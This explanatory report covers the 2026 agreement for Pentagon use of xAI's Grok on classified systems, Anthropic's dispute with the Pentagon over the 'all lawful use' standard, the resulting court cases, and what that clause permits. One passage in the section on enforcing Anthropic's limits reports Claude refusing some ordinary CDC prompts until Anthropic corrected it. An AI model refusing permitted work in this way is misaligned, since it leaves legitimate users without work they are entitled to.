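# The February 2026 agreement to use xAI's Grok in the Pentagon's classified systems

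## The agreement and its background

In February 2026 Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, signed an agreement that allows the US military to use its AI model Grok in classified systems. The New York Times broke the news on 23 February, and a defence official confirmed the agreement in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that the Pentagon, the US defence ministry, was demanding of its AI suppliers. Under this standard, the military may use the model for any lawful purpose, and the supplier sets no further limits.

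Until then, Claude, made by Anthropic, was the only such model on the military's classified systems. The military uses those systems for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios. Anthropic had refused the "all lawful use" standard because it did not want Claude used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. The Pentagon was threatening to drop Anthropic and would then need another model. Grok was the first to become available on the Pentagon's terms.

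Axios reported that it was not yet clear whether xAI would fully replace Anthropic, or how long that would take, and defence officials admitted that removing Anthropic's Claude would be very difficult. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* quotes The New York Times as writing that xAI's model was "not considered as advanced or as reliable as Anthropic’s".

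The early accounts of the deal rest on unnamed officials. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* cited a senior Pentagon official who described Grok as already on board for classified settings. Axios also cited an unnamed official, who may be the same person, and xAI did not answer Axios's requests for comment. In the week of the signing, Michigan Public (2026) reported that xAI had approval for classified settings, but on 7 March Metz (2026), in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, wrote that the Pentagon was not yet using xAI's technology there. OpenAI had by then announced its own agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, five days after the first reports about Grok.

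On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). (President Trump gave the department that name by executive order in 2025, but an official change would take an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.) One of the companies was SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. The announcement did not mention the February signing, so it is unclear whether the May agreement confirmed, extended or replaced the earlier one. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract while others were still settling details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The department did not say when the models would arrive or how much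 money was involved.

### What a language model does for an analyst or a planner

Grok and Claude are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and computer code and then reply to whatever a user types. Vincent describes the output of such systems as "convincing but not always correct".

Intelligence analysts usually have far more material than they have time to read. With a language model, they can ask a question in ordinary English, get a summary of the reports and sensor data that the surrounding software supplies, and then check it. Planners can also ask for possible courses of action. In a 2023 demonstration by Palantir, a data analytics company whose software brings language models into military systems, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received information and several proposed courses of action, and moved parts of the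 plan forward in the same window. The scenario illustrated features that Palantir was still planning, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Sean Batir, chief technology officer for the military's Maven programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop options. He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer vision, the software that finds and labels objects in images. An unnamed official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS takes that figure from Manson's book and offers no measurement to support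 it. Other tasks are closer to office work, such as searching uploaded documents or looking up the rules on which intelligence may go to allied countries.

### xAI and its names

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and released Grok that November. The company merged with his social network X in March 2025. On 2 February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it was buying xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). The purchase valued xAI at $250 billion and made it a SpaceX subsidiary three weeks before news of the Grok agreement broke.

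The names have changed since the agreement, which makes the records hard to follow. Official lists of suppliers since May 2026 name SpaceX, and *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, adds in brackets that SpaceX "now includes xAI". The business became SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, after Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

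Government products carry yet another label, Starshield, which is SpaceX's brand for government work. When Grok arrived on the military's unclassified chatbot portal in August 2026, the Department of War announced it as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) dated the underlying contract with "Starshield AI" to more than a year earlier, although the Pentagon's 2025 announcement names the contractor as xAI. All these labels refer to the same model family and owner. This report uses the name xAI for the company from here on.

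### The contracts of July 2025

xAI's formal work for the Pentagon began before the dispute with Anthropic. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and actual payments can fall well below it. The money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering a single question. CDAO mentioned warfighting, intelligence and office systems as areas of use, but the Pentagon did not specify the missions, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted. xAI presented a product line for US agencies, Grok for Government, straight after the announcement.

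All four companies received pilot contracts in July 2025, but seven months later only Anthropic's model was running on classified systems. The July award left open where the military could use Grok. xAI made a separate agreement for unclassified work in December 2025, and the February 2026 agreement covered classified systems.

### Networks, Impact Levels, Maven and GenAI.mil

The US military separates its computer networks by how secret the information they carry is. Everyday unclassified work runs on NIPRNet, which connects to the internet through controlled access points. Secret material travels on SIPRNet, and more highly classified work has its own systems.

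When the military rents computing from outside companies, it grades each cloud service by Impact Level (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines these levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, including data from unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers information up to Secret. Providers must run IL6 services on dedicated equipment, separate from their other infrastructure, and users connect over SIPRNet or another approved circuit. The guide does not cover information classified above Secret. The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement referred to IL7, which Breaking Defense calls "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

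DISA authorises individual services, not whole companies, so approval for a chatbot at IL5 does not admit the same company's model to IL6. Impact Levels reflect the sensitivity of data and the harm that would follow if it leaked, changed or became unavailable. They do not measure accuracy, so a model authorised at a high level can still give wrong answers.

The Maven Smart System is Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces. It shows drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Users can review a target that computer vision has flagged, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result. Language models connect to Maven through a Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Maven had more than 20,000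 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

GenAI.mil is a web portal that gives Pentagon staff commercial chatbots for unclassified work. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth launched it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini and told staff to use it daily for tasks such as research and writing documents, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). Every tool on it has IL5 certification, according to the Department of War. Later that month, the department's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* promised Grok on the portal in early 2026. Staff got it at the end of August. This agreement covered only unclassified work and is separate from the February 2026 agreement on classified systems.

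### How Claude came to be the only model on classified systems

Anthropic's lead began in November 2024, eight months before the Pentagon's four contracts. It joined Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to defence and intelligence customers, and Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude would run in a Palantir system with an IL6 rating on Amazon's cloud. Palantir already had approval for classified work, so Anthropic could reach Secret-level users without first building its own classified service. The July 2025 contract then expanded Anthropic's work, and the Pentagon also used Claude outside the Palantir partnership to analyse imagery and other intelligence, according to Metz.

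Accounts differ on why Anthropic was ahead. Metz credits its partnership with Palantir, while Michigan Public reported that defence officials had judged Claude the most advanced and secure model for sensitive military work. Both can be true, but the dates suggest that the partnership was the main cause, since it opened the classified route before the Pentagon chose its four contractors. Claude's quality may better explain why rivals took so long to catch up. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

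In mid-February 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all available in unclassified military systems, and their makers were negotiating over classified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in remarks quoted by CSIS that classified networks are protected systems that "take a lot of work to integrate on", and that he could not simply switch on a few other models. He later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", whoever the supplier was, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some leverage in the contract talks and gave the Pentagon a strong reason to sign with a second supplier quickly.

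The talks had begun over a memo of 9 January 2026, in which Hegseth called on AI companies to remove restrictions on their technology. The memo's date comes from a New York Times story of 23 February, part of which is in TelecomLive's *Pentagon summons Anthropic chief in dispute over AI limits*. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the renaming of AI in government had also reached the Pentagon, where CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office by late November.

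### Timeline, July 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. |
| 9 December 2025 | Hegseth launches GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini. |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon and xAI agree to put Grok on GenAI.mil for unclassified work. |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth's memo calls on AI companies to remove restrictions on their technology. |
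| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX announces its purchase of xAI. |
| 23 February 2026 | The New York Times reports that xAI has signed an agreement for classified use of Grok, and a defence official confirms it to Axios. |
| 27 February 2026 | Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that bars its technology from defence work. OpenAI announces its own agreement hours later, according to Metz. |
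| 1 May 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, for IL6 and IL7 networks. |
| June 2026 | Court filings disclose that the military used a government version of Grok in Maven during the war with Iran. |
| 2 July 2026 | Senator Elizabeth Warren's office publishes a letter to the Pentagon about its AI contracts. |
| Late August 2026 | A federal district judge rules against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, as Vincent reports. A second case remains before the appeals court in Washington. |
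| 31 August 2026 | Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini on GenAI.mil. |
| 10 September 2026 | Michael tells reporters that about 90% of the transition away from Anthropic's models on classified systems is complete, according to Vincent. |
| October 2026 | xAI, by now SpaceXAI, takes the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. |
| 24 November 2026 | Vincent reports on unanswered questions about the Pentagon's renamed AI office. |

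## Anthropic's refusal and the opening for xAI

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over Claude's terms months before xAI signed. In autumn 2025 they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. This account comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026).

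### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. They covered "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", by which he meant weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. Anthropic's usage policy for the military worded the same limits as a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

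Amodei objected to mass surveillance mainly on the grounds of rights. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but considered domestic mass surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He cited data that the government can already buy without a warrant, such as records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Amodei accepted that some of this may be legal today and argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. An "all lawful use" contract would therefore permit some of what he wanted to prevent. According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

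Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he did not think today's models were reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, and he feared the weapons would endanger both troops and civilians. He still wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

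The two limits left the military a wide range of uses. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence.

Sources differ on how Anthropic enforced the limits, but their accounts are compatible. Fortune (2026) reported that the limits were partly in the contract and partly in safeguards built into Claude. Judge Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor see what the military typed. Anthropic's training, some of which also shapes Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, can lead a model to decline a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, because the agency was using the commercial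 version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But once a model was running on a military system, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that a company's executives should not decide what the armed forces may do, because elected politicians make the laws that bind the forces and commanders answer to those politicians. Hegseth wrote on X that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company wanted "an operational veto". On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful operation takes over part of a public decision, even if its reasons are sensible.

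Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he disagreed that limiting two uses of a product amounts to making those decisions. The Pentagon's argument is stronger on surveillance, where Amodei conceded that some of what he opposed may be legal. A supplier that forbids legal surveillance sets a stricter rule than Congress has. The limit on weapons is closer to a manufacturer's warning that a product is not ready for a certain job, though the Pentagon can answer that it tests each model before use and can judge that for itself.

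The Pentagon's other main argument was about emergencies. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but the call could delay a commander under attack. A purely contractual limit can also hinder officers who intend to honour it, because they have to decide, possibly within minutes, whether an operation counts as autonomous warfare, and the company may read the term differently.

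Anthropic and the Pentagon had already disagreed about the existing policy. In an order of 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. mentioned a recent dispute over military uses that the Pentagon believed the policy allowed. The court also wrote that Anthropic had ruled out uses the Pentagon considered essential, and cited Hegseth's January memo as support. In the sentence the court quoted, Hegseth asked for models without such constraints but did not name a mission that Anthropic's limits had blocked.

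Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. The Pentagon's case therefore relies more on principle and future emergencies than on a documented failure.

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. In a memo on AI strategy on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This made the term in dispute with Anthropic a requirement for all AI suppliers. Anthropic's existing terms did not meet the requirement, so a supplier willing to accept it became more valuable.

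Amodei explained his proposed limits in an email on 15 January. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was not the right one.

By then both sides were also arguing in public. Press reports in January and February described their positions, citing mostly unnamed people, and quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won’t allow you to fight wars". Amodei called for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay published in January, and discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February.

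The January raid in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, added to the tension. Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, but did not describe what Claude did.

The Pentagon and Anthropic later disagreed over whether the company had objected to how the military used its model. Michael stated in a declaration of 17 March that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He did not name the executive, and the parts of the declaration that Judge Lin described do not name the operation, but he was probably referring to the dispute over the Maduro raid. Scientific American reported that Anthropic denied contacting anyone to signal disapproval of a particular operation.

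The evidence shows only that an executive asked a question. Judge Lin found that the official record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Both sides accepted that before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection.

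The raid still gave the Pentagon a reason to want another supplier. The Pentagon was using Claude in live operations and had no other model on its classified systems, so losing Claude would have affected those operations immediately. In February, a senior official told Axios that Hegseth was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and that the company would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this", Scientific American reported.

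News of xAI's agreement came on 23 February. The next day Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon. Judge Lin's account of the meeting relies on a statement by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

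xAI's signature made that last remark more credible, although Grok was not yet running on classified systems. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that allows the government to compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

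Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand and repeated his offer of a smooth transition.

### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that depended on it, including the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out.

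Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Taken literally, this would have forced defence contractors to drop Claude even for work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded in court that no law gave Hegseth the power to impose this ban.

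The Pentagon had already wanted an alternative to Claude to strengthen its negotiating position and reduce its dependence on one company. The six-month limit meant it needed one by the end of August. Contractors that had built Claude into their products for the Pentagon also needed an alternative.

The paperwork followed the announcement. Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

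### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which dates from a 2010 defence act, allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. There must be a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Before acting, the secretary must consult officials, determine in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. Anthropic challenged its designation under this law in the federal district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post.

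The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the Pentagon used through section 4713 of Title 41. The act allows a shortened procedure when national security is urgently at stake. An excluded company can take its case directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). A victory for Anthropic in San Francisco could therefore leave the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in place under this act.

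| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| First decision | 26 March: Lin blocks the designation and both orders | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Next step | The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold in August | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

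On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which preserves the existing position while a case continues. It blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay.

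Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the harm to each side and left open whether the designation was lawful, calling the questions "novel and difficult". Anthropic faced financial losses that they called "relatively contained", while a suspension would have forced the military to keep working with "an unwanted vendor" of important technology during a war. The judges noted that the Pentagon was not stopping its contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, so the exclusion was much narrower than Hegseth's post had suggested. They expedited the case because Anthropic had raised substantial objections.

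In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his post, and Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin did not accept the government's argument that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

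She also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a fair chance to respond. Given that chance, the company could have corrected a basic technical error. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, and he repeated the warning in his declaration of 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model already in use.

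The remaining concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future model before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. By that reasoning, Grok poses the same technical risk, and Anthropic differed in that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company.

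Lin ruled that Congress had aimed section 3252 at hidden sabotage, so it did not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found procedural faults. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth did not discuss milder measures in his letters to Congress. Lin also said the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model, were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government won on some points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

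The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the 2018 act, ruling for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao had questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk under the act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

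The September ruling left the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 act in place. It did not overturn Lin's judgment, which concerned the older law, the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic, and Trump's order to other agencies. But the two courts disagree on how far judges should trust the Pentagon's risk assessment, and on whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for basing key parts of its reasoning on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The court had not decided on the request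 by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. That record makes a rehearing plausible, but three cases are too few to predict one with confidence.

### Why xAI signed before OpenAI and Google

xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard while its rivals were still negotiating. On 23 February a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal" because of the complex issues involved. Another of Axios's sources could not say whether OpenAI would accept "all lawful purposes". The New York Times described Google as close to an agreement, but a defence official told Axios that Google was not much further along than OpenAI.

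Google also faced pressure from its staff. On 26 February, more than 100 workers sent a letter to Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, asking for limits on military use of Gemini similar to Anthropic's, Fortune reported, citing The New York Times. The letter came after xAI had signed, so it cannot explain why xAI was first, but it shows that Google would have faced opposition from staff if it had agreed quickly.

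The simplest explanation for xAI's speed is that it did not contest the main condition. It also had a commercial reason to hurry. Rivals' models were already competing with Grok in the military's unclassified systems, but none had yet joined Claude on the classified ones. This motive is an inference, because xAI did not explain its decision to Axios. Its lead in signing was short. OpenAI announced an agreement, with terms it had negotiated, on 27 February, four days after the first reports about Grok.

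### How far the refusal explains the agreement

xAI had held a Pentagon contract since July 2025, before Anthropic's refusal, and agreed in December to supply Grok for unclassified work. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that Grok would go onto its networks. By 23 February xAI had signed an agreement for classified use. Hegseth's ultimatum, Amodei's final refusal and Trump's ban all came later, so none of them can have caused the agreement.

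The earlier stages of the dispute could have influenced the December agreement and the January announcement, since the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions since autumn 2025. Those two events show that the Pentagon wanted Grok, but they do not show what it would have done if Anthropic had accepted its terms from the start. It would help to know when xAI's talks about classified systems began, but neither Axios nor Judge Lin gives a date.

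The Pentagon had other reasons to add suppliers. Michael later called it a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. If Anthropic had agreed, Grok would probably still have reached those networks, alongside Claude.

The refusal more likely affected the agreement's timing and importance. Axios reported that the Pentagon sped up its talks with OpenAI and Google as it prepared for a break with Anthropic. It probably had the same reason to hurry with xAI, although Axios did not report this directly. The ban then turned Grok from an extra model into a possible replacement. A court victory for Anthropic would not necessarily reverse that, since even Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

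## What "all lawful use" permits

Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order on 9 January 2026, about six weeks before xAI's agreement became public. What the standard permits depends on who interprets the law and how much the law forbids.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The order comes near the end of the Department of War's (2026) six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Most of the memo is about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

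Hegseth put the passage on contracts under the heading of "responsible AI". He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also rejected models with ideological "tuning" and gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity.

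In a speech on 12 January, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as truthful AI that the military uses securely and "within the laws governing the activities of the department", as LexBlog quotes him. He announced the same day that Grok would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

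The memo does not contain the clause, and LexBlog noted that the Pentagon had not released the wording. Defense One read the order as requiring uses of AI to meet only the legal standard for military force in general, with no stricter standard for autonomous systems. But Hegseth did not withdraw the Pentagon's existing policy on human judgement, so commanders could interpret the combination in different ways. In March, a letter from the U.S. Senate called the memo "conspicuously silent" on governance.

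The standard then spread beyond the Pentagon. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted rules requiring AI suppliers to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026, *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*). On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for an AI supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The test is a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, as quoted by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A supplier that accepted the standard in February but kept objecting to particular uses could therefore lose its contract.

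### How the clause works

Suppliers often restrict how the government may use their products. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the contract starts from the supplier's standard terms, including any acceptable-use policy, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The Pentagon made its July 2025 awards to xAI and three rivals through "other transactions", which are agreements for research and prototypes that fall outside the main procurement rules. Under such an agreement, the supplier has only the rights it negotiates.

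An "all lawful use" clause settles most of that negotiation in the Pentagon's favour. When an officer wants to use a model for a task that its maker dislikes, the officer decides, with advice from military lawyers, whether the task is legal. If they conclude that it is, the contract permits it, and the supplier cannot object on ethical grounds or because its policy for other customers forbids it.

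A supplier that believes the task is illegal can still complain, but probably too late to matter, since a ruling could come months or years after the operation. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". Under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and can seek money afterwards. The law that provides this process does not cover other transaction agreements, so a supplier with one has only the dispute procedures it negotiated.

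The Constitution and surveillance laws bind the government whatever its contracts contain, so the "all lawful use" clause does not make an illegal act legal. Restating those laws in a contract may still give the supplier a remedy it would otherwise lack. OpenAI, for example, generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's constitutional rights, but it could argue that the same conduct broke its agreement.

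The supplier gives up the right to forbid legal uses. Depending on the rest of the contract, it may still control how it trains the model, what the model refuses to do, when it releases new versions and what its staff will help with.

The most contested question is whether "all lawful use" covers a model's training and refusals. A model may decline a legal request because its maker trained it to avoid similar ones, or because a separate filter blocks the answer. A clause about permitted uses does not necessarily require the supplier to change this training or remove these filters. However, Hegseth asked for models "free from usage policy constraints", and Tillipman argues that this phrase can reasonably cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. The civilian draft rules were more explicit and would have barred AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own discretionary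 policies.

Contract papers that the government released to The Intercept show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number as the released text. OpenAI says the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the language and that the final contract does not contain it. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

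The papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but they do not establish what OpenAI accepted. The signed document dates from 17 days before xAI's agreement was reported, so the Pentagon may well have asked xAI for the same thing. No public document shows whether it did.

Control over updates depends largely on where the model runs. If the supplier runs the model in its own cloud, the supplier can change filters while the military is using the model. If the model runs on a military system, the supplier may have no access after delivery, as Judge Lin found with Claude. The supplier can still decide what goes into the next version.

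Support staff can help users and warn them when a model is unsuited to a task, but they have no authority over the operation. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

An intermediary can weaken the supplier's position further. When the military uses a model inside another company's software, as it did with Claude through Palantir, the supplier's rights may depend on its contract with that company. A supplier can also have several agreements covering different routes into the same department. The military has used Grok inside Palantir's Maven, so xAI's agreement with the Pentagon may not contain all the terms that apply.

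A supplier's last resort is to end the contract, which removes the model entirely but cannot undo past uses. Ending it may not be possible in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

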